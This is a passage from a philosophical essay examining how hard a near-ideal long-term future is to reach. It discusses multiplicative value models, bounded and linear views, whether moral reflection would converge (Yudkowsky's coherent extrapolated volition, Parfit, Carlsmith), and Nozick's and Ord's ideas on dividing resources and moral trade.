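Disagreements about wellbeing, such as the one over "happiness machines", could spoil the future in the same way, and so could disagreements about variety. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* compares a future full of varied, fulfilling lives with one in which the same number of people all live identical copies of the highest-scoring life. Most people would much prefer the first, but if only total wellbeing matters, the second is at least as good. According to the article, MacAskill himself has become troubled by this.

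Even the treatment of time could matter. Suppose that in 2100 a government can improve the following year, at the cost of making every year from 2270 onwards, for almost a million years, worse by half as much. Discounting each year by 2 per cent relative to the one before makes this a good deal. Someone who gives every year equal weight would see it as a disaster. (Moorhouse and MacAskill start the losses in 2250, but at that date they would outweigh the gain even after discounting.)

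These examples show that often no option is acceptable on every reasonable view. They don't establish that common-sense utopia is worth less than half of the best feasible future, which would require an account of how much value each flaw removes.

### Multiplying the flaws

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that one very low score makes the overall value low. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The scores average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

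If *N* independent factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their expected product is 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 for five factors. With five factors, the 75th percentile is 0.034 and the 99.9th is 0.48, so even an unusually good future in this model is far worse than the best ones.

The table compares this model with three alternatives. The last column gives the chance that a future is worth at least half as much as one at the 99.9th percentile.

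| Model | Average | 99.9th percentile | Chance of at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent factors, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| Ten independent factors, multiplied | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| Five factors that always match, multiplied | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Five independent factors, averaged | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

The choice between multiplying and averaging matters most, since the same five independent factors make good futures rare if we multiply them and common if we average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying by analogy, arguing that a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain may be closer to an average level of wellbeing than to the best. That seems right about pain, but it is less clear that a happy, free society with too little diversity has lost nearly all its value. If no single flaw could remove more than half of the value, so that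 each factor lay between 0.5 and 1, the average product would be 0.24 instead of 0.03.

It also matters whether the factors are independent. A patient, well-informed society might get many things right together, and a fanatical one might get many wrong. Replying to comments on the summary, Moorhouse noted that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any single factor on average. In the table, the expected value rises more than fivefold. Neither perfect correlation nor complete independence is realistic, and nobody has measured how correlated the factors are.

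Carl Shulman, a researcher who also commented there, argued that if value depends on a great many fragile factors, fixing one still leaves the others wrong. He thought far more was at stake in worlds where wealth, better knowledge and bargaining reliably put things right. MacAskill replied that Shulman would be right if there were a hundred factors, but that if there were only five, a society might already have got four right.

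*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to the essay series, objects that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction, such as one where a civilisation spreads suffering wildlife across the universe or punishes wrongdoers without limit. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model by itself, because two negative factors multiply to give a positive score. Moorhouse explained in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that he and MacAskill set bad futures aside to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider such futures very unlikely. The omission is serious for rival views, because the scholar may regard a universe of ignorant bliss as worse than nothing, which no score between 0 and 1 can express.

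### Views that want all the resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for their conclusion without the product model. They call a view *fussy* if futures that are mostly great by its standards are a narrow target, and *easygoing* if they are a broad one. As a rough guide, a view is fussy if such futures have less than a 1 per cent chance of happening when people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes.

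Linear views, which hold that each region of space and time adds to the total independently of the others, are fussy by this standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible, and common-sense utopia, confined to the solar system, would achieve far less.

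An ideal future also requires people to use the galaxies well. If each region's value counts separately, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the ideal is to repeat it as often as possible. That arrangement might be as large as a planet with a long history or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running a simple experience of bliss. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best arrangement to be far better than nearly all others. They suspect that the value of experiences, like wealth, city sizes and scientific citations, follows a distribution in which a few cases are enormously larger than the rest.

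Moorhouse and MacAskill draw part of their evidence from human ecstasy. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss his epilepsy brought. In a survey they cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that Russell and Dostoevsky were probably exaggerating. The survey also relies on memory, and it measures intensity, which may not be what makes an experience valuable. We can't infer from either kind of evidence how much value a distant civilisation could get from a given amount of matter.

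They write that a mostly-great future on a linear view needs almost all available resources, nearly all of them in a very specific use. Their definitions require less. A mostly-great future needs half the value of the best feasible one, so half the resources in the best use would be enough, even if the rest produced nothing. The share needed falls to about 44 per cent if the rest are a tenth as productive, and to about 17 per cent if they are 40 per cent as productive. This is a demanding target when nobody is aiming at it, but it leaves more room for two views to share the universe than "almost all" suggests.

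### Views with an upper limit

Someone who prefers common-sense utopia to a tiny chance of the best possible future may hold a *bounded* view, on which value has an upper limit. If the limit is low enough, the view is satiable, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are fussy anyway.

Some bounded views apply the limit to the value of the whole universe. If the universe is vast, it probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch, so Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that these views will be linear in practice.

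This depends on the shape of the curve. Let *T* be the total amount of good in the universe, measured so that common-sense utopia adds 1 unit, and suppose humanity could add at most 100. If the universe's value is *T*/(1 + *T*) and there are no other civilisations, common-sense utopia is worth 51 per cent of the best humanity could do. If other civilisations already provide 10,000 units, it is worth about 1 per cent, as Moorhouse and MacAskill would expect. But if the universe's value is 1 − e⁻ᵀ, it is worth 63 per cent in both cases, because the other civilisations shrink the value of everything humanity might do by the same factor. A bounded view about the whole universe can therefore be easygoing, although it will also imply that humanity hardly matters.

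Other bounded views put the limit on the difference that humanity makes. These have an odd consequence. They can favour an option even when an alternative gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value. They must also say how to combine good things, *g*, with bad things, *b*. If *v* is a curve that levels off in both directions, there are two obvious ways:

- *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*), which limits the goods and the bads separately
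- *v*(*g* − *b*), which limits only the balance between them

Suppose that *v*(*x*) = 1 − e⁻ˣ for positive *x*, and that *v*(−*x*) = −*v*(*x*). One world has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and no bad. If goods and bads have separate limits, so that *v* applies to each separately, the first world scores 0.37 and the second 0.99. If the limit applies to the balance of good over bad, the first world scores slightly higher.

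A view that limits the value of good and bad things separately is fussy about suffering. If a common-sense utopia is halfway to the upper limit, a similar amount of bad is halfway to the lower one. A civilisation that filled every reachable star system could then fall short of being mostly great by devoting one part in 10²² of its resources, about one star system's worth, to bad things. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

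Limiting the overall balance of good and bad produces an easygoing view, but they consider it implausible. A future might contain a million galaxies of good things, a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things, and one star system with a common-sense utopia. The good and bad galaxies cancel out, so the view would call this future mostly great because of that one star system. They also think it strange to place any meaningful limit on how bad a future can be. Yet without such a limit, a small risk of disaster can outweigh almost anything. If the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, extinction is better than a gamble that has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst future and otherwise guarantees the best.

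The commenter OscarD proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a slowly rising function of population, a variable-value view like the one in the table of populations. This avoids the problem of the cancelled galaxies, because one more happy star system barely changes the average. MacAskill agreed, and traced the proposal to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. But he replied that the view must still be applied only to the difference humanity makes, that it does not let us judge each region separately, and that it would probably favour extinction in the near term.

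All the easygoing views have drawbacks, but so does the linear view. On the linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future is better than the certainty of common-sense utopia, which many people would find harder to believe than anything a bounded view implies. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that an easygoing view is difficult to state precisely. This doesn't show that the people who will disagree about the future hold fussy views, since few people have worked out their values this precisely.

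### The choice of scale

All these percentages depend on how the ends of the scale are defined. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* pointed out that extinction doesn't have a single value, because humanity could die out violently next year or peacefully after a billion good years. One author agreed in reply that the essay should at least have specified near-term extinction.

The upper end of the scale is more problematic. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value to 1 at the 99.99th percentile of futures, and the same discussion raised the question of whether anything important happens in the best 0.01 per cent. Their five-factor example uses the 99.9th percentile instead. Using the 99.99th raises the benchmark from 0.48 to 0.64 and lowers the chance of reaching half of it from 1.6 to 0.6 per cent. By their rough 1 per cent standard, this change alone moves the view from not quite fussy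 to fussy.

Treating the 99.99th percentile as the "best feasible" future doesn't work when there are many more factors. If the value of the future is the product of 200 independent factors, its mean is hundreds of thousands of times higher than its value at the 99.99th percentile, because almost all the expected value comes from the best 0.01% of outcomes. The "best feasible" future would then be far worse than the best possible one, so a model with hundreds of factors needs a different benchmark.

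Moorhouse warned in the discussion thread against assuming that a future is bad because it achieves only a small fraction of the best possible value. A world that achieves a hundred-thousandth of what was possible might still contain more joy, freedom and discovery than humanity has ever known. On a linear view, finding another reachable galaxy would lower the score of every world that doesn't use it, without making anyone's life worse.

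We can't tell whose loss is greater by comparing percentages of each view's own best. Moorhouse and MacAskill face this problem when they consider someone who is unsure which view is right. Suppose she divides her confidence equally among three views, which value common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future. Averaging these values to about 0.53 assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, which made the best feasible future vastly better on a linear view. If we had fixed the gap at the same size on every view, we would then have had to give a familiar amount of good less than a billionth of its former weight on the linear view. Moorhouse and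 MacAskill call this absurd and conclude that views without an upper limit should count for more.

If the hedonist and the scholar would each lose 90 per cent when the other's view is optimised, it doesn't follow that their losses are equally important, or that an arbitrator should treat them as equal.

### Missing the target when someone else is aiming

People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Likewise, a view's supporters could achieve their ideal if they controlled the future, even if very few outcomes would qualify. How well that outcome suits everyone else depends on whether their ideals are similar.

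The product model can show how quickly a future that is ideal on one view loses value on another as the two views disagree about more factors. Suppose five factors determine the future's value for both the hedonist and the scholar. The hedonist is in charge and achieves a perfect score on all five by her standards. The scholar has exactly the same standards for some factors. On each of the others, his score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the rest.

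| Factors on which they agree | Scholar's average score | Chance that he gets at least half of his best |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 0 | 0.03 | less than 0.1% |

Even if the scholar agrees with her on four factors out of five, he has an even chance of losing more than half of what he wanted. If the factors were averaged, the same agreement would guarantee him at least 80 per cent. His prospects are worse than the table suggests if the remaining disagreement is a direct conflict, because a perfect score for her on that factor then means a score near zero for him, and he loses nearly everything.

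Moorhouse describes a possible conflict of this kind in the discussion thread. Some people think a great future must keep recognisably human values. Others think it must be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. Both groups want to prevent an obvious catastrophe from advanced AI, and they may have little reason to argue until they have done so. He thinks they might be able to compromise. But if the value of the future is the product of several factors, and who inherits it is one of them, each group could find the other's success almost as disappointing as the catastrophe they had worked together to prevent.

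## Whether reflection would lead to one ideal, 2004 to 2025

The two groups in Moorhouse's example would not need to compromise if further thought led one to adopt the other's view. People change their minds about values, and sometimes they can identify the mistake they had made. If disagreement about ideals comes mostly from such mistakes, the hedonist and the scholar would want the same future after enough thought.

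### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turned this hope into a goal for a very powerful AI. He did not trust its programmers, including himself, to choose values for humanity, so the AI would work out what people would want under better conditions and act on the wishes they had in common.

In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, since Fred would choose it if he knew the truth. To *extrapolate* someone's volition is to predict what he would choose if four things about him changed:

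- He knows more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- He thinks faster or more cleverly, and so finds better ways to get what he wants.
- He is more the person he wishes he were. Fred might want to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believe that hatred never justifies killing and hope to outgrow it.
- He has "grown up farther together" with everyone else, so the AI has to predict how people would influence one another.

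Knowing more and thinking faster corrects mistakes about how to get a diamond. Fred's hatred is a harder case, because the AI has to favor one of his desires over another.

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction. *Spread* is how uncertain the outcome is, *muddle* is how much the person's wishes contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to him as he is now.

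The AI would consider how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need more agreement to steer towards a narrow range of futures than to avoid one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them.

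These rules work much better for shared goals than for ideals. Nearly everyone wants to prevent disease, and a healthy world can still develop in many ways. The hedonist's ideal, by contrast, allows only a very narrow range of futures, which scholars strongly oppose. An AI that followed the rules would probably cure the disease but not pursue the hedonist's ideal. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want the AI to give "emergency first aid" and not to decide their future. Later in the same paper, he became less sure that the AI should start with these rules, because they might make it too hard for people to adopt better ones.

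He also held that the AI must not force people's wishes to cohere, since humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't yet made, the AI should keep their options open. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should stop, safely and visibly. The programmers could then try a few other plausible definitions of "want", and a "Last Judge" could approve or reject the result. If none of the definitions worked, the project would have failed.

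Yudkowsky had several reasons to expect at least some coherence. People disagree partly because they get facts wrong or reason badly, and partly because of impulses they would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out when everyone's wishes are added up. Suppose 45 people want group A to do well and group B to do badly, 45 want the reverse, and 10 want both groups to do well. If each wish counts for one point, the wishes of the 90 cancel out and both groups end up 10 points ahead. But none of the 90 has changed their mind. The 10 could also include both hedonists and scholars, who wish everyone well but disagree about what that involves.

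Even if most people did agree, the result might be terrible for the rest. Yudkowsky worried that only 20 per cent of people might care about kindness, and that the other 80 per cent could then agree to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings. He called this a real possibility, but thought programmers who built in a safeguard against it would be imposing their values on everyone else.

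### Parfit's mountain

The British philosopher Derek Parfit looked for convergence among existing moral theories. In *On What Matters* (2011), he writes that if we disagree with others and have no reason to think we are more likely to be right, we should at least doubt our view, and that we may even have reason to doubt that anyone could be right (quoted in Roth-Isigkeit, *Konvergenz und regulative Funktion*, 2016). According to a review of Volumes 1 and 2 in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he was concerned with whether moral progress is possible.

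Parfit argued that three major moral traditions disagree much less than philosophers had assumed. Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept, and contractualists look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Consequentialists judge by results, and Parfit used a version that looks for the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. He argued that improved versions of all three lead to the same principles, so their supporters are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Times Higher Education's *On What Matters, Volumes I and II* gives his combined "triple theory", which holds that an act is wrong exactly when principles that pass all three tests disallow it.

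When people with different starting views reach the same conclusion, this is some evidence that there is a truth to find, but the evidence is weaker if someone selected those views because they lead to the same conclusion. In *The Lure of the Peak*, Kitcher (2017) sees considerable justice in the complaint that Parfit picked out only those parts of the three traditions that already resembled one another. According to *Parfit’s Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, the theories converge on moral rules, and Parfit's triple theory leaves out *act consequentialism*, which judges each act directly by its results. Act consequentialists are among the people most likely to want to fill the universe with bliss.

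People who agree about which acts are wrong may still disagree about the ideal future, because forbidding the same acts leaves many permissible futures to choose from. The triple theory also refers to the principles that would make things go *best*, and the hedonist and the scholar disagree about what is best, so they could both accept the theory's wording and get different principles from it. Parfit's list of things that matter includes rich people giving up some luxuries and ceasing to overheat the atmosphere. People with many different views can support these aims, as they can support ending hunger. A review in the London Review of Books adds that we are still far from the summit of the mountain in Parfit's metaphor, whichever side we climb.

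### One person with many ideal selves

Whether two people would agree on reflection depends on what each would conclude alone. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examined the popular theory that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. He had been inclined to accept it because it explains how we can be wrong about our own values without assuming that moral facts exist independently of us.

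The theory works well for simple mistakes. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. If he knew this, he would stop worrying about its happiness. Other cases require more than facts. Giovanni thinks he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy such a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that there is no important difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and the facts don't determine which.

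There are many ways to idealise him. He could learn everything, imagine each option vividly, or create thousands of copies of himself to argue and vote. These procedures might give different answers, and so might the same procedure if he read the same books in a different order. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose among them:

- Giovanni could rely on full information alone, but this still leaves him to resolve the conflicts among his own values.
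- He could use the procedure he now favours. But he may be torn between several, and this would leave no room for the thought that the one he favours is a mistake.
- He could use the procedure that his idealised self would favour, but he first needs a procedure to find out who that is. Many would approve of themselves afterwards, just as a thoroughly brainwashed person might be glad of the brainwashing.

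Insight is also hard to distinguish from damage. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists, and a bliss-producing machine whose users come out believing that nothing is better. If the scholar tried the machine and became a hedonist, other hedonists would say he had learned something, while other scholars would say he had become an addict.

An idealised self may change so much that it no longer seems like a guide. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that are probably not conscious. This being insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake, for reasons Carlsmith can't understand. He doesn't know whether to trust it or to regard it as an alien that happens to have started out as him.

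Carlsmith still thinks that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would devote the world to eating bricks or torturing cats. Reflection could therefore rule out many bad futures without choosing a best one, roughly as Sen's partial ranking does. Beyond that, Carlsmith thinks people have to decide for themselves which possible selves to listen to.

If he is right, whether the hedonist and the scholar would agree on reflection may depend on the procedure they use to reflect. Each would then have a motive to prefer the procedure that favours their own side.

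### If there is a moral truth

Forethought sets out the most detailed recent case against relying on convergence. Reflection alone would produce a mostly-great future only if most people with power reached the same accurate view and acted on it. They would also need to want what is best, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor and also believes this is best may lack that motive, and she might carry on as before if she learned that something else was better.

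*Moral realism* holds that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If it is right, people who start with very different views might converge on the truth. But that truth may be far from anything people now want. Forethought expects that most of us would find the correct view weird or even alien, and might not act on it even if we learned it.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. *Internalists* say they do, at least to some extent. If so, people may avoid learning moral truths that would require them to give up a lot, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. *Externalists* say a person can sincerely believe she ought to give and feel no inclination to do so. If they are right, everyone could come to accept the moral truth without changing how they act.

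This is a good reason not to take motivation for granted, but it doesn't show how strong the resistance would be. People have accepted some very strange claims in physics, though doing so rarely requires them to give up what they love. Many people might adjust if moral truth required only slightly more concern for strangers, but they would probably resist if it required replacing humanity with blissful computers.

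### If there is no moral truth

*Antirealists* deny that there are moral truths of this kind. People might still converge if their values started close together and they reflected in similar ways. Forethought replies that too many questions would remain open even between people who agree about nearly everything.

Carlsmith's two classical utilitarians might each regard the other's universe as a waste. To share one ideal, they would have to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Shared human preferences may not help much, because nobody has had most of the possible experiences. Even familiar pleasures differ greatly. In a passage that Forethought quotes from an earlier book, Parfit compares quenching a great thirst, listening to music, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child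 is happy. He thought these had no distinctive quality in common.

One reply is that everyone is drawn to some experiences and repelled by others, so the two utilitarians could look for the experiences that attract people most. Forethought answers that people also value some unpleasant experiences, such as hard exercise, and that what repels one person may appeal to another.

Non-utilitarians have even more to settle, including which goods matter besides pleasure, how to weigh them against each other, and how quickly the value of each levels off. If twenty independent questions remain and two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they have only a 12 per cent chance of agreeing on all twenty. But the questions may not be independent. If one shared way of thinking produced all the answers, the chance of complete agreement could be close to 90 per cent.

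Many views also don't require complete agreement. The two utilitarians need to choose nearly the same experience only if the best one is far better than the alternatives, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect. If thousands of different experiences were at least 90 per cent as good as the best, the utilitarians could choose different ones and lose little value. The case against convergence without moral truth therefore relies heavily on the earlier claim that the target is narrow.

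### Why past progress is weak evidence

Forethought gives several reasons, apart from the mixed survey trends, not to expect moral change to continue until people agree on an ideal. An optimist might cite the abolition of slavery, the spread of democracy and the improved treatment of women as evidence that it will.

We learned our values from the society that these changes produced, so naturally we approve of the changes. Forethought compares this to watching the sun set over the sea, an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, where each person on the beach sees a line of reflected light leading to them. People in any period might likewise see history as leading to their own values.

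The changes may also have had causes other than better reasoning. Liberal values might have spread because of who won particular wars, because they suited industrial economies that depended on educated workers, or because people were pressured to conform. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. This is weak evidence of what they would have concluded without the pressure.

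There has also been less progress by the standards of some moral views than by those of others. A total utilitarian may regret that families have become smaller. Forethought estimates that more than a billion people would now live in the United States if the fertility rate there had never fallen below four children per woman. A total utilitarian may also regret the growth of prisons and factory farming, although utilitarians disagree about how to weigh these changes.

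Past reforms often succeeded because the people who suffered could protest and strike. Farm animals and people who never come into existence can do neither, and engineers might design digital workers that enjoy their servitude and never object. If protest drove moral progress, that progress may stop before it reaches these cases.

Past improvements may still have been real, and abolition is still a good example of people giving up a view they could not defend. But many explanations fit the same history, and only some of them predict further agreement.

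### What better advice could settle

Forethought accepts that future AI advisers could greatly improve moral thinking. They could correct factual mistakes and point out errors in reasoning that people would recognise at once. For example, good forecasts could end some disputes about euthanasia. They might also introduce arguments that no human would have thought of.

It is less clear that people would ask for this kind of help. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to pursue it. An environmentalist or a religious believer might similarly want an adviser who takes certain convictions as given. Forethought also imagines someone about to buy a birthday present for their partner. Years of reflection might convince them that their partner's interests deserve no special weight, but many people would buy the present anyway.

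This reluctance can be reasonable. Someone who is deeply unsure of her values has much to gain from open-ended reflection, but someone with firm convictions could lose what she now cares about most. If there is no moral truth, she may not gain anything that makes up for that loss.

### Walkers who leave the same spot

Today's moral agreement might also reflect how little thinking people have done so far. Forethought compares people to walkers who leave the same spot. They must still be close together after 10 metres, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles even a small difference in direction will put them far apart. Technology could push moral views further apart if some people remained much as they are and others redesigned their minds.

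A footnote describes a different model, in which each walker wanders at random. The distance between two walkers then typically grows only with the square root of time, so if they walk for 10,000 times as long, they end up 100 times as far apart, compared with 10,000 times for walkers who keep to straight lines.

Neither model includes anything that draws people together. The table shows the effect of adding a pull towards a point shared by everyone. Each view moves one unit in a random direction at every step. In the columns with a pull, it first moves 1 per cent of the way towards the shared point. The figures are typical distances between two views.

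| Steps | Start together, no pull | Start together, pull | Start 100 apart, no pull | Start 100 apart, pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 100 | 99 |
| 100 | 14 | 9 | 101 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10 | 173 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 10 | 1,418 | 10 |

Even a weak pull toward one ideal eventually makes an enormous difference. But people who start with similar values drift apart at first whether or not there is a pull, so their early divergence would be weak evidence either way. People who start far apart are a better test, because only a pull brings them closer.

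Even with the pull, the two views remain about 10 units apart. That might be close enough on an easygoing view, but on a fussy one it could still mean losing most of what was possible.

### What might pull people together

Shared human nature might lead people to the same ideal after reflection, because they have similar brains and emotions and grow up depending on others. Two people who seem to disagree may respond to an argument in the same way once both understand it. Some readers of Forethought's essay also expected that, after reflection, they would still want people like themselves to get what those people want. Forethought compares this expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that he and a classmate will be best friends forever, since in both cases the people involved might change beyond recognition.

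Shared human nature would explain why people come to agree about kindness or fairness, but it seems less likely to make them all favor the same kind of experience out of a vast number that nobody has had. Forethought therefore doubts the common belief that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. If the ideal is very specific, similar starting points may not be enough for people to agree on it, and something would have to guide all kinds of minds to it.

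Better arguments could lead people to one ideal. If the case for the correct view is much stronger than the case for any other, thinkers with very different backgrounds should gradually accept it, as they do in mathematics. Parfit tried to show that this convergence had already begun. But mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, while Giovanni and his critics may not agree on whether a simple principle should override a strong intuition.

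Direct experience is perhaps the most promising route to agreement. It is hard to imagine being in agony without believing that you are in pain. On one theory, the goodness of an experience is just as evident to the person having it, and having it makes her more likely to believe that it is good. People who disagree about whether bliss is good would then need to feel it rather than argue about it. Even people who cared only about themselves might end up seeking the same experiences. If total wellbeing is also what makes the world good, this could bring them close to the best future without anyone aiming at it.

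Forethought sees some merit in this theory but has little confidence in it. The best experiences may be so alien that no human could have them and remain the same person. People who want those experiences for themselves would also have no reason to create more people to share them. The scholar can also admit that bliss is obviously good and still believe that knowledge is good, because feeling how good one thing is does not show that nothing else matters.

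### Observations that would favour each side

Forethought suggests acting mainly as if convergence were broad because more is at stake in that case, though this doesn't make broad convergence more likely. If nobody converges and you have a billionth of all power, increasing your power a hundredfold might raise the value of the future by about a millionth of what you could achieve with all the power. If convergence is broad, you could match this by raising humanity's chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand, assuming the future would then achieve a tenth of its potential. Forethought thinks a person who devoted her life to the problem could do better than that.

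If people with very different values reflected separately, by different methods, and their values moved closer together, that would be evidence for convergence. The evidence would be stronger if minds unlike ours did the same, since shared human nature could not explain the result. Those minds would have to be independent, because AI advisers that had learned from the same human writing might agree only because of what they had read. Yudkowsky's condition that people grow up "together" raises a similar problem, since people can come to agree by influencing one another as well as by finding the truth.

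The strongest evidence against convergence would be if people's values kept diverging even though they accepted all the same facts and arguments. It would also count against it if copies of one person reached different values after reading the same books in a different order.

The region from the earlier example could provide a smaller test. Suppose it had a district of bliss and a district of study, and many hedonists and scholars spent a year in each, in random order. After some time back home, they would say which district they preferred.

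| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Both groups prefer the same district, whichever they visited first | Experience draws them together |
| Most people prefer the district they visited last | They are forming habits |
| Each group keeps its original preference, though both describe the two districts alike | Their values differ |

If both groups preferred bliss, the hedonists would have good evidence of convergence. A scholar who had stayed at home might still say that the bliss had worked like a drug, and the trial could not rule that out.

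## Whether trade and division can satisfy rival views, 1974 to 2025

If the hedonists and the scholars spent a year in each district and kept their original preferences, they could then live apart, the hedonists in the district of bliss and the scholars in the district of study. Neither group would have to convince the other, and nobody would need to know who was right.

### A framework for many communities

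Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, proposed something similar for a whole society. He listed about forty very different people, including Elizabeth Taylor, Socrates, Picasso and the Buddha, and thought no single kind of life could be best for all of them. He concluded that the state should protect everyone's rights and otherwise let people join whatever communities they like. Essential Scholars (2023) calls this arrangement a "meta-utopia" because it is a setting for many attempts at an ideal society. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) points out that Nozick meant this argument to be independent of the book's earlier case for a minimal state, so a reader can reject that case and still find the framework attractive.

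The framework suits people who care mainly about how they themselves live. It does less for people who care about how everyone lives, and even a weak concern of this kind can add up across many communities. Suppose the scholar gives his own studious community 50 points and subtracts 1 point for every other community that chooses passive bliss. His total is 30 if 20 communities choose bliss, but −49 if 99 do, even though he cares fifty times as much about his own community as about any other.

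Nozick could reply that the scholar has no right to decide how others live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick still held in 2001 that a society may force people only to respect one another's negative rights (rights against interference). So the scholar may try to persuade the blissful communities but may not compel them. This settles who gets to decide, but the scholar still loses just as much by his own standards.

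The framework also leaves out how large each community should be. A hedonist who wants as much bliss as possible in the world gets only a hundredth of the possible bliss from a community with a hundredth of the land. She would like more land and might be able to offer her neighbours something for it.

### Trades between people with different morals

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord studied exchanges that are possible only because the parties have different moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, and Victoria gives only about $100 a year to charities for the poor. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. For a small sacrifice each, Paul directs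 several hundred more dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

People who directly oppose each other can trade too. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the gifts cancel out, so both would do better to give the money to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both support. The trade can still make sense if they somewhat overestimate their own campaigns. If Rebecca thinks her side uses money twice as well as Christopher's, she thinks the two gifts together help her side as much as a single $500 gift to her campaign. She should still agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam if she thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

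Rebecca and Christopher's trade requires a third use for the money that they both value, and step three of the argument implies that such uses will become scarce once the world has solved its shared problems. But Victoria and Paul's trade only requires Victoria to care more than Paul about one issue and Paul to care more than Victoria about another, which could remain true however rich the world became.

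A few people have tried moral trade on a larger scale. Before the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states to exchange votes. In 2000, a supporter of the minor candidate Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore, and in return a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. Gore gained a vote where it might decide the result, and Nader lost nothing, because votes from any state counted equally towards the 5 per cent he needed for federal funding. A federal appeals court later ruled that such exchanges were legal. In 2012 another site, Repledge, planned to cancel out opposing donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before anyone could use it.

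Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his diet. Friends can ask each other, and strangers could deposit money that they would lose if they cheated. She would find it harder to know whether he would have become a vegetarian anyway, which even Paul may not know. Trade could also reward bad behaviour, since someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start doing so hoping that a vegetarian will pay him to stop.

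A moral trade makes things better according to each party's views, but not necessarily according to anyone else's. The hedonist and the scholar could agree to divide an untouched forest between bliss and study, and an environmentalist would regard the deal as a disaster. Ord expects the benefits to outweigh such harm if people with all sorts of views take part. He guesses that the total gains will be smaller than those from ordinary trade, though perhaps still large.

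### When a mixture helps both views

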